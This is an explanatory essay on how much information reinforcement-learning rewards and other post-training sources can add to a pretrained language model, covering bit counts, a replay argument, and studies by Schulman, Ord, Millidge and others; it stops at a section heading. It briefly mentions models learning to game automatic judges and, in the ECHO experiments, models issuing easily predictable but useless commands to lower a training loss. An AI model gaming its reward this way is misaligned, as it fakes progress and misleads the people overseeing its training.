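# How much can post-training add to a pretrained model? Information-theoretic bounds and what they show

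## What is being counted when people count the bits in training?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It takes a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the string and running the program again produces a completion. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, starts from the same description. The program's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts.

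Developers train such a model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text, and the result is called a base model. All later training is called post-training. Since 2024, a growing share of post-training has been reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

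Reinforcement learning of this kind has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but some researchers suspect that it adds very little to the base model. They argue that a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, that a training run collects a limited number of scores, and that a skill like solving olympiad problems surely takes more bits to specify than those scores can provide. They conclude that the skill must already have been in the base model and that the rewards merely selected it. Whether this follows depends a good deal on what the bits measure.

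### One answer, three kinds of training

Suppose a web page in the pretraining data contains a thirty-token worked answer to 17 × 24, ending in 408. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the token on the page more probable. One pass over the answer gives thirty corrections, each specifying one token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The loss, or penalty, at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token on the page.

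Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same procedure to answers that people wrote or selected for training. It quickly changes how a model responds. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that he had found it astonishing that fine-tuning on text resembling conversations soon made such a model conversational and left its knowledge from pretraining intact.

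Policy-gradient reinforcement learning needs no worked answer. The model writes, say, a hundred attempts, and a checker compares only the final number in each with 408. In Karpathy's illustration, three of the hundred are correct. Training then raises the probability of every token in those three attempts, including those in any mistakes the model later corrected. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Each complete attempt is an episode, and the single score at its end is an outcome reward. Developers can also score the intermediate steps, which is called a process reward, but Karpathy thought it hard to assign partial credit automatically without the model learning to game the judge.

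As formulas, the two kinds of update look almost alike. For a given answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, supervised training moves the weights $\theta$ along

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

and the policy gradient moves them along

$$A \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{t-1}).$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's own attempt, and the advantage $A$ is a single number, the attempt's reward minus a baseline, which is often the average reward over several attempts at the same problem. If eight of thirty-two attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets $A = 0.75$ and each failure gets $A = -0.25$. The checker affects the update only through $A$, whereas supervised training supplies the string $y$ itself from outside. People who count bits start from this contrast, although an attempt can also include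 outside material, such as the output of a program the model runs.

### Bits, entropy and description length

A bit is the information gained from learning the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a friend picks one of 1,024 equally likely cards, you can find it with ten such questions, each of which halves the number of cards left. Learning which card it is therefore gives 10 bits. In general, learning that an event of probability *p* has happened gives log₂(1/*p*) bits, so less likely events give more information.

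Now suppose the friend will not name the card and only replies "right" or "wrong" to a guess. "Wrong" rules out one of 1,024 possibilities and gives log₂(1024/1023), or about 0.0014 bits. "Right" gives the full 10 bits but comes once in 1,024 times. A blind guess therefore gives about 0.011 bits on average, some 900 times less than hearing the name. Supervised training resembles hearing the name, and an outcome reward resembles the reply to a guess. The gap is this large because the guesser knows nothing about the card. If only two cards were possible, the reply to one guess would give a full bit, the same as hearing the name. The information a reward gives thus depends on how good the model's guesses already are.

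The averaging in that example is what entropy measures. The entropy of an uncertain outcome is the average number of bits one gains by learning it:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

It is 10 bits for the card, 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.011 bits for whether a blind guess is right, and 0 bits for an outcome that is certain in advance.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the friend answers a halving question truthfully, the reply and the card share 1 bit of mutual information. If the friend mishears one question in ten and gives the opposite answer, the figure falls to 0.53 bits. If the friend ignores the question and answers by tossing a coin, it falls to zero, though the reply still has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between a score and any other quantity is at most the score's entropy, and it may be much lower.

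Description length applies to a single object, whereas entropy and mutual information are averages. It is the number of bits in the shortest known message from which a receiver can rebuild the object, given what the receiver already has. A record of a million coin tosses takes about a million bits, while a million digits of π can be sent as a few lines of code. Sending the text of *Middlemarch* takes several million bits if the receiver lacks the book, but only the title if the receiver has it. This last case matters most for post-training, because the receiver already has the base model.

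Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/4 can encode it in 2 bits, so the loss in bits, summed over a text, is the length of the compressed text. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) builds a measure of learning on this identity. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) instead starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, and adapts it so that the program can use a pretrained model. No general procedure can compute this length, so a measured length is an upper bound, which someone may lower by finding a shorter program.

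"The bits in training" can mean the bits in the rewards received, the bits needed to describe how the weights changed, or the bits in the shortest recipe that gets a base model to perform. A small value for one does not imply small values for the others.

Engineers can cap the size of a weight change by training an adapter, a small set of numbers added to a model while its original weights stay frozen. The usual way to build one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices, and LoRA replaces each matrix $W$ with $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter for it has one column in $B$ and one row in $A$, or 8,192 numbers in total, and a rank-8 adapter has eight times as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training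 begins from exactly the base model, and every later change has to fit into $A$ and $B$. *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, motivates the method by saying that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights for an update that comes from a megabit or a gigabit of data.

### From LeCun's cake to the essays of autumn 2025

The argument draws on a comparison Yann LeCun made in March 2016, while DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, was objecting to a claim that true AI needed no further breakthroughs. As Information Age reported in *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*, he compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, meaning learning from raw data without labels, was the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning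 was the cherry. He said researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry, but not the cake.

LeCun continued this theme in *Predictive Learning*, a keynote at the NIPS machine-learning conference that December, arguing that machines had to learn predictive models of the world from unlabelled images, video and text. His slides for *A Path to AI* the following month (LeCun, 2017) give numbers for the layers. Reinforcement learning gets a few bits for some samples, supervised learning gets 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and unsupervised learning gets millions. He calls the millions "unreliable bits" on one slide, and notes on another that the comparison is "Not a jab at RL".

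The slides also quote the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on why quantity should matter. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so setting every synapse takes around 10⁵ constraints per second, and Hinton saw no source for these except perception. *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, a 2018 conference tutorial, repeated the cake analogy and applied it to ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million pictures, each with one of 1,000 labels. Each label carries log₂(1000), or roughly 10 bits, so the labels total about 12.8 million bits. The pictures, uncompressed at low resolution, total around 500 billion bits. LeCun (2019) kept the bit counts and renamed the cake "self-supervised" learning, which includes next-token prediction.

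LeCun's analogy was about learning from scratch. Once models pretrained on text existed, the question became how much supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could add to them. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues gave an early answer for supervised fine-tuning, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style of response to use. Their evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to make a base model follow instructions well. Critics replied, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues recount, that on many tasks performance keeps improving with far more fine-tuning than that. Lambert was among these critics, but his Interconnects post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* defends a broader view of post-training as drawing out what the base model holds.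 The main counterargument he records there is that post-training teaches specific skills, and the evidence for it is the very large datasets used to fine-tune earlier open models.

The version about reinforcement learning spread in autumn 2025. On 29 September, Thinking Machines Lab observed that supervised learning supplies bits in proportion to the tokens in an episode, while a policy gradient gets roughly the same number however long the episode is. On 9 October, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the shift to reinforcement learning had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Karpathy made his remark about the straw later that month.

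They drew different conclusions. Thinking Machines Lab inferred that reinforcement learning needs little storage capacity, and then tested this with small adapters. Ord inferred that reinforcement learning can push a narrow skill past the human range but will bring fewer unplanned abilities with it. Ord also warned that an upper limit on information does not determine how much a model learns or how useful that learning is. The exact wording of a hasty online comment, for example, takes many bits but is worth little. Karpathy complained mostly about noise, but also said that a model trained this way can find solutions no human would have come up with, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewards only select.

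So the strong form of the claim, that rewards carry few bits and *therefore* reinforcement learning selects skills the model already has rather than teaching new ones, goes further than any of these three. The AI researcher Beren Millidge discusses it in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) as an argument people have made in various versions. Millidge at first agreed with the information-theoretic reasoning, then became puzzled because it suggests that reinforcement learning should barely work, whereas strong gains often appear within as few as ten training steps. A defender can reply that fast gains are what one would expect if the pretrained model already had the skill. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test unless somebody can define "already had the skill" independently of the bit count.

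### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation is training that brings out an ability the model already had, and teaching is training that gives the model an ability it lacked. In Donoway and colleagues' terms, fine-tuning either surfaces predictive structure that was present but hard to access or encodes structure that was absent. Elicitation is clearly enough for a base model that knows the capital of Peru but answers a question about it with five more quiz questions, since it only needs to pick up the format. A model that has to use the vocabulary of a language invented last week clearly needs new information, because its pretraining data did not contain those words.

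*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper on measuring this distinction, points out that a model that could do something dangerous but lacks the right prompt poses a different risk from a model without the ability. Donoway and colleagues add that unlocking a latent ability may take very little data and computing power, so people with few resources could do it.

But the meaning of both words is disputed. Test scores before training are not enough to distinguish a latent ability from a missing one, since both can score zero. Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that the superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" and "capabilities" precisely, which lets its supporters and critics read the same results in opposite ways. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish between raising the probability of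 behaviours the pretrained model could already produce and changing what it can practically reach.

What a model can "practically" do depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A language model of the usual design gives every token some probability above zero, so in principle a base model can already write any proof or program, though the chance may be tiny. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in 10,000 attempts and, after reinforcement learning, nine times in ten. Someone who allows the base model ten attempts will almost certainly conclude that it lacked the ability, while someone who allows it 100,000 will see about ten correct solutions and conclude that the ability was there from the start.

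## How many bits can rewards put into a model?

The information that rewards can put into a model has an upper limit, however one defines an ability. The easiest way to derive this limit is to imagine two people carrying out the same training run.

### Replaying a training run

Suppose Ana trains a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Her program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise. Ben wants to produce the same trained model. He has everything Ana has except the answer key, including exact copies of the base model, training code, prompts and random seeds. A seed is a number that determines every random choice a program makes, such as which token to pick.

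Both start their programs. Ben's weights, prompt and seed are the same as Ana's, so his computer writes the same first attempt as hers, token for token, even if it runs to ten thousand tokens. His program then has to wait for the score, because the update depends on it. Ana sends him one digit, a 1 or a 0. Ben's program makes the same update as hers, the two models are identical again, and both computers write the same second attempt. After *N* episodes Ben has Ana's model, and Ana has sent him *N* digits.

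Given what Ben had at the start, the final weights therefore have a description length of at most *N* bits, even if training changed every one of several billion weights. A run of three episodes can produce at most eight different models, one for each string of three digits, and a run of *N* episodes can produce at most 2ᴺ. Any information about the answer key in Ben's model must have come from those digits or from his starting materials.

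To write this as a formula, let $Z$ be everything Ben had at the start, $K$ the answer key, $r_1,\dots,r_N$ the rewards and $\theta_N$ the final weights. The vertical bar means "given".

$$I(\theta_N;K\mid Z)\;\le\; I(r_1,\dots,r_N;K\mid Z)\;\le\; H(r_1,\dots,r_N\mid Z)\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(r_i\mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1},Z)\;\le\; N$$

Ben computes the weights from $Z$ and the rewards, and processing a message cannot add information about its source (the data processing inequality). The weights therefore contain no more information about $K$ than the rewards do, and the rewards contain no more than their own entropy. That entropy is the sum of each reward's entropy given the earlier rewards, and a pass-or-fail reward has an entropy of at most 1 bit. The same argument applies whether $K$ is a list of answers, a set of software tests, or the taste of a human judge.

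Large training runs are not perfectly repeatable, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Ben would also need a record of those differences. They are noise unrelated to the answer key, so they belong with the seeds. But prompts and any outside text that enters an attempt, such as a web page the model opens, can carry real information. The formula leaves this information out because it counts only what arrives through the rewards.

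### Why the model's own text adds nothing

A long attempt need not bring in more information than a short one, even though a policy gradient computes a correction for every token and changes billions of weights. Ben's computer generated the attempt before Ana sent him anything, drawing each token from the model's own probabilities, which are the same whether the key gives 408 or 409. A token on a web page, by contrast, comes from outside, so it can contain something new to the model.

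John Schulman, writing with Thinking Machines Lab, makes the same argument about a single update. The update $G$ is the advantage $A$ times $S$, the gradient of the attempt's log-probability. Given the history of the run, $S$ is independent of the unknown reward function $K$. Hence

$$I(G;K\mid \text{history})\;\le\; I(A;K\mid S,\text{history})\;\le\; H(A).$$

If the advantage can take $B$ different values, its entropy is at most log₂ $B$ bits, whatever the size of the model. For a pass-or-fail task with a fixed baseline, you could compute both possible updates to an eight-billion-parameter model before grading the attempt, and the grade would only determine which one to apply. When the baseline is the average over 32 attempts, each advantage has more possible values, but the 32 pass-or-fail results determine all 32 advantages, so together the advantages carry at most 32 bits.

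Schulman restricts the claim to policy gradients. A method that also trained the model to predict its future observations, as model-based reinforcement learning does, might give the model far more information per episode. Even for policy gradients, the figure is an upper bound, because the information a reward provides depends on how good the attempts are. If no attempt earns a reward, the advantage has zero entropy and the model learns nothing.

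### The totals for two real runs

In one experiment, Schulman and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Schulman used this figure to predict that a very small adapter could hold everything the model could learn from the rewards.

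The 320,000-bit limit is higher than necessary if each problem has only one correct answer. Attempts that end in the same answer then get the same score, and at most one of the answers can be right, so a problem's 32 scores depend only on which of the model's answers, if any, is correct. That leaves at most 33 possibilities, or about 5 bits (log₂ 33) per problem, so the whole run could provide at most about 50,000 bits about the answer key. The real amount is lower still if attempts nearly always pass or nearly always fail, because a predictable score has little entropy.

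Schulman's other example is much larger. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, as it reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5,324,800 episodes. At no more than one bit per episode, the rewards supplied at most about 5.3 million bits, or 0.67 megabytes. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

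The reward in that run was the sum of a score for accuracy and a score for format, which checked that the model had put its reasoning and its answer between the required tags. The format score doesn't raise the ceiling, because Ben has the few lines of code that compute it and needs only the accuracy digit from Ana.

The 0.67 megabytes is a tiny fraction of the data a model processes in pretraining, but it is roughly enough to hold the compressed text of *Middlemarch*. A student who already knows algebra can learn a great deal of mathematics from a book of that length.

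### Ord's comparison per token

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compared the number of bits a model can receive per token processed in training, rather than the total. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Taking into account how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, when the model can predict most tokens fairly well from the preceding text, Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits per token.

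For reinforcement learning on long reasoning, Ord used the length of DeepSeek R1's attempts at AIME problems. The first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem, and the May 2025 version about 23,000. With more than 10,000 tokens per episode and one bit of reward at the end, the model receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer, Ord used figures from the evaluation organisation METR. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, and o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guessed that such a task requires writing about a million tokens, so the model receives less than one bit per million tokens.

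The gap is thus about 30,000-fold for long reasoning and 3 million-fold for agents. The gap in cost may be wider, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate tokens. Beren Millidge points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that generating tokens costs more than reading them on current hardware.

The 3 bits are also a ceiling, because they measure how surprising a token is, and the weights may not retain all of that information. Ord checked the figure against GPT-4, assuming about 10¹² weights stored at about 30 bits each and 10¹³ tokens of training text. That gives about 3 bits of storage per token, and Ord was surprised at how well it fitted. But Schulman cites experiments on synthetic data in which networks could store only about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 bits per token of its training text, and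 Ord's gaps shrink to about 2,000-fold and 200,000-fold. These gaps are still large enough to make reinforcement learning look inefficient.

Ord considered giving partial credit as a way for each reward to carry more bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

Bits per token has a more basic problem as a measure of what training is worth, because the rate depends heavily on how long the attempts are. If a developer trained a model to answer 17 × 24 in a single token, the ceiling would be one bit per token, ten thousand times the rate for long reasoning, and nobody would expect the model to become better at proofs. Ord's numbers are informative about how many tokens it takes to provide a bit, but much less so about what that bit can do.

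Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied the computing power used for pretraining by about 100. In a follow-up essay, *How well does RL scale* (October 2025), Ord estimated that a comparable gain from reinforcement learning would require multiplying its computing power by about a million, and wrote that this fits with its low information efficiency. But if reinforcement learning were less efficient by a constant factor, each gain would still take only 100 times more computing power than the last. To explain a factor of a million, its efficiency would have to fall during training. It does fall somewhat, since DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's attempts got steadily longer over the run, and longer attempts mean fewer bits per token. That might explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it.

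### Depth without breadth

Reinforcement learning has worked very well even though rewards carry so little information. Ord's best guess is that it can make a model very good at the tasks a developer trains it on, and that the shortage of bits limits how wide a range of tasks it learns. For example, the AI company DeepMind's programs for Atari video games became far better than people at single games, but training on one game usually got in the way of learning another. Its Go program beat the best human players but could not play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, and each new GPT model had abilities that surprised the people who released it.

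The most direct evidence since then supports the view that the gains are narrow. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with the same models before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points on the others. Results varied widely between models. One programming model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it, while a mathematics model gained 5.1 points in its own and 1.7 elsewhere.

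Because those 18 models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. Training on a knowledge-heavy subject helped with mathematics and programming, but did not reliably help with other knowledge-heavy subjects.

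Other observations seem to point the opposite way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed AI models' scores on standard tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. One underlying factor, which the group labels general capability, accounts for most of the variation. Epoch AI also measured how closely the ranking of models on one test agrees with their ranking on another, and found a median correlation of 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that every ability it can measure has so far followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality.

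Neither is strong evidence against Ord's conjecture. Companies apply reinforcement learning to many kinds of task at once, and newer models usually have better pretraining, so scores could rise together even if training one skill didn't improve any other. Anthropic's examples are mostly programming and research, which Anthropic has good reason to train for. Ord's prediction concerns abilities that nobody trained, and general tests are poorly suited to detecting those.

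Even if the narrowness is real, a shortage of bits may not be the cause. Millidge agrees that reinforcement learning doesn't generalise far, but thinks that pretraining doesn't either, and only looks general because predicting arbitrary text trains a model on a huge mixture of small tasks. On this account, models are narrow because their tasks were narrow, and more bits about the same tasks would not help. If Ord is right, supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of worked answers, which supplies many more bits, should transfer better than rewards on the same problems. Millidge's explanation implies that the way to get breadth is to reward a wider range of tasks, even with few bits for each. Hu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results fit both explanations.

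### From a limit on information to a limit on ability

The replay argument bounds how many different models a run can end in and how much the final weights can reveal about the answer key. It does not bound how good those models are. That would require the further assumption that a large gain in ability needs a large amount of information from the rewards, which is false in general.

Suppose that all of Ana's problems are multiplications. Ben can then work out every answer with a pocket calculator, so he no longer needs her digits. Given what he has, the rewards carry zero bits, and he can replay the entire run alone. The model may still go from getting a fifth of the products right to getting nearly all of them. The same applies to Go. The rules determine who has won, so anyone with the rules, the code and the seeds could replay the training of a program that learns by playing against itself,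 without receiving any bits from outside. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned in this way and became far stronger than any human player. In such cases, the model improves through computation. It makes many attempts, the program checks them, and each update changes the next attempts.

The same number of bits can also produce different gains. Millidge reports that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts works less well than a policy gradient, and finds this puzzling because fine-tuning computes a loss on every token, which should give it a large advantage if every token counted as information. The replay argument shows that the tokens add no information, because Ben's computer can generate the attempts for either method and Ana only has to tell him which ones passed. Both methods therefore get one digit per attempt, and the difference must come from how they use it. Millidge gives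 no figures for the comparison, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the difference.

Millidge's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that the few bits from rewards all concern the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting a token in the middle of a solution concerns incidental wording, which is noise for the purpose of solving the problem. He compares the effect to what happens in pretraining when engineers suddenly reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. The noise in training falls, and the loss drops sharply within hundreds or thousands of steps. That improvement is spread thinly over everything the model does, but he suggests that in reinforcement learning a similar improvement goes into one kind of task.

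The limit does bind in some cases. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 runs, using three learning methods, that trained models to memorise a random number between 1 and *N*. Models that received the number itself needed about the same few episodes however large *N* was, while models that received only a right-or-wrong reward needed a number of episodes proportional to *N*. No amount of computation helps with a random number, because nothing in the base model or the code gives any information about it. The same would hold for a list of passwords or the vocabulary of an invented language, if rewards were the only source of information about them.

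Competition mathematics lies somewhere between multiplication and a random number. The answers follow from definitions that the base model has seen many times in pretraining, but finding a proof may take strategies that it seldom uses. To prove that R1-Zero's rewards could only have selected abilities the base model already had, one would need to show that raising its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% takes more than 5.3 million bits, for someone who has the base model and can run the training code. Neither Schulman nor Ord estimates this number. Millidge thinks that reinforcement learning succeeds when the required change is a small number of bits away from the base model, and that it could never teach a model language from scratch. That is plausible, but Millidge does not measure how many bits the change takes for mathematics.

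## What else carries information into the model during post-training?

Ben needed only one digit per attempt because he started with copies of everything else Ana used. Developers choose or produce most of those things after pretraining, and some of them hold far more information about the task than the rewards do. We can estimate how much by taking them away from Ben one at a time and working out what Ana would have to send him instead.

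### Training before the rewards start

Developers often train a model further on text selected for the task before they apply reinforcement learning. Besides supervised fine-tuning, this may include mid-training, which resembles pretraining on a narrower and better selection of text, such as code or medical databases. If Ben has only the original base model, Ana has to send him the information that text added.

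The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its open model OLMo 2, so we can roughly compare how much information each stage could add. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.14 terabytes of mid-training text, 939,000 supervised examples and 29,900 problems for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab puts the loss on typical datasets at about 1 bit per token, which is lower than Ord's 3 bits. At that rate, and assuming four bytes per token, the mid-training text compresses to about 1.3 trillion bits. The supervised examples come to about 470 million bits if they average 500 tokens. The rewards would add at most 3 million bits, even with 100 scored attempts at every problem.

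Much of this is not about the task, though. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, estimate how much each token of a worked answer owes to the question. They give a frozen copy of the starting model the answer so far, once with the question $x$ and once without it, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the next token $y_t$:

$$i_t=\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

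A connecting word such as "therefore" is about equally likely either way, so it scores near zero, while a number taken from the question scores high. Gu and colleagues trained models with more weight on the high-scoring tokens, and these models did better on mathematics and programming tests than models given ordinary supervised fine-tuning. So a supervised example supplies many bits, but a developer may do better by ignoring a good share of them.

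Mid-training can add knowledge to a model. For *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), Thinking Machines Lab trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on the lab's internal documents, which could not have been in its pretraining data. The model's accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, while its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 45%. If a company then applied reinforcement learning to such a model and published only the final scores, readers could easily credit the rewards with knowledge that came from the documents. A base model's pretraining data can cause the same mistake. Schulman's team used a Llama model for its smaller mathematics experiments because the Qwen models' pretraining data included material that improves performance in mathematics.

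### Text the model reads but is not trained to predict

If Ben doesn't have the 10,000 competition problems from Schulman's experiment, Ana has to send him those too. At 100 tokens per problem and 1 bit per token, that takes about a million bits, roughly three times the 320,000 that the rewards could carry at most. The order of the problems could hold another 118,000 bits (log₂ of 10,000 factorial), but it usually comes from a random seed or a simple rule like "easy problems first", which Ana can send in one sentence.

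The selection of problems can also carry information. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, and kept only tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved at least once in 16 attempts. This filter gives up to one bit per candidate task about what a much stronger model can do.

The terminal's output is another source of information. An episode in these experiments had up to 16 turns and 16,000 tokens. On other models' attempts at two sets of tasks, Qwen3-14B's loss on terminal output was between 0.24 and 0.39 per token, or roughly 0.35 to 0.56 bits if the loss is in nats, as is usual. A thousand tokens of output held several hundred bits that the model could not predict, while the test at the end of the episode gave at most one bit. If Ben has a copy of the files and programs in Ana's test environment, his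 terminal prints the same output and she doesn't need to send it. But if the model opened a live web page, she has to send the page.

Some of this can reach the weights, even though a policy gradient applies its loss only to tokens that the model wrote and so does not train it to predict a web page. The correction for each written token depends on everything the model had read before writing it. For a weight matrix $W$ that multiplies an input vector $x$, the update is a sum of terms of the form $\bar y\,x^{\top}$, where $\bar y$ is an error signal. When the model answers a question after reading a web page, some of the vectors $x$ were computed from words on the page, so the update depends partly on the page. Two runs in which the model reads different pages will end with different weights, even if every attempt in both runs passes.

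For example, suppose a page gives the height of a new tower as 212 metres, the model copies the number into its answer, and the answer is marked correct. The update makes the model more likely to write 212 after reading that page, and perhaps slightly more likely to write it without the page.

Barbero and colleagues found a trace of this kind for prompts. They gave post-trained models only the marker that opens a user's turn and let the models continue. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, wrote out questions from its reinforcement-learning data, although that training never rewarded it for predicting questions. Some of these questions may also have been in its pretraining data, so repeating them doesn't by itself prove that the model learned them during reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues make no claim about how many bits of the data the weights hold.

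For terminal output, the effect seems to be weak. Shrivastava and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their models much better at the tasks but barely changed how well they predicted what the terminal would print. They then added a second loss that trains the model to predict the output, with a small weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy gradient}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction of output}}.$$

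For the 14-billion-weight model, the loss on terminal output fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on one set of held-out tasks and from 0.39 to 0.31 on another. The pass rate on TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of 89 terminal tasks, rose from 5.17% to 10.79%, or from 23 to 48 successes in 445 attempts (five per task). A smaller model went from 12 successes to 23. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) adds a similar loss, with a rule for selecting which observations to train on.

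The gain on TerminalBench-2.0 almost disappeared (35 successes instead of 34) for a model first fine-tuned on about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger model. The fine-tuned model still improved on easier tests. It may have already learned from the demonstrations much of what it could learn from the terminal output.

### One score and billions of changed weights

How observations leave a trace helps settle a dispute that followed *LoRA Without Regret* in October 2025. On X, the AI researchers Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who later co-wrote the ECHO paper, and Aryaman Arora discussed whether an update carries only one bit when the gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. The score only scales that gradient.

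Another objection, from Susan Zhang, is that the limit of one bit per episode comes from using a single pass-or-fail score, so a developer who scored every token could get past it with the same kind of algorithm. Ahmad Beirami questioned the comparison with supervised learning. If the model's attempts pass with probability $\alpha$, a correct answer from outside provides about log₂(1/$\alpha$) bits about the task. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits, whether the answer is 100 tokens long or 10,000.

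On the gradient itself, the answer depends on what the information is about. Let $G$ be the update from one episode, $r$ the pass-or-fail score, $K$ the answer key and $O$ everything the model read from outside during the episode. $Z$ again stands for what Ben has, including the current weights, the prompt and the seed. $G$ is then fully determined by $Z$, $O$ and $r$, so

$$I(G;K,O\mid Z)\;\le\;H(O\mid Z)+H(r\mid O,Z)\;\le\;H(O\mid Z)+1.$$

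If the model reads nothing from outside, the first term is zero and the limit is one bit again, because the score only determines which of two updates Ben applies.

For someone without the seed, $G$ contains many more bits, possibly enough to reconstruct parts of the attempt. These extra bits describe the model's random word choices and contain no information about the answer key. At most one bit in the update is about whether the answer was right.

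This reasoning supports the one-bit limit for a model that solves mathematics problems without tools. For an agent that browses the web, $H(O\mid Z)$ can be thousands of bits per episode, and the weights may retain some of them. Nobody has measured how many. Until someone does, a count of rewards gives an upper bound only on what the agent learned from being scored.

### What the developers choose

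Developers also put information into a model by trying several versions and keeping the best one. If they save 100 checkpoints (copies of the weights at different points in training) and release the one with the highest test score, their choice adds log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Choosing among 1,000 combinations of settings adds about 10 bits.

A few bits like these can determine whether a run works. Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$, so their choice carried at most 2.8 bits. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 helped, but at 0.2 some runs collapsed because the models learned to issue commands whose output was easy to predict and useless for the task.

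Reward design isn't a separate source of information, though it takes much more effort than picking a checkpoint. Ben can replay the run from the rewards alone, without the program that computes them, so the ceiling for the scores already covers whatever the design contributes to the weights. A developer who reads failed attempts and writes new practice problems in response does add more information, but it enters through the prompts.

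### Scores with more than two values

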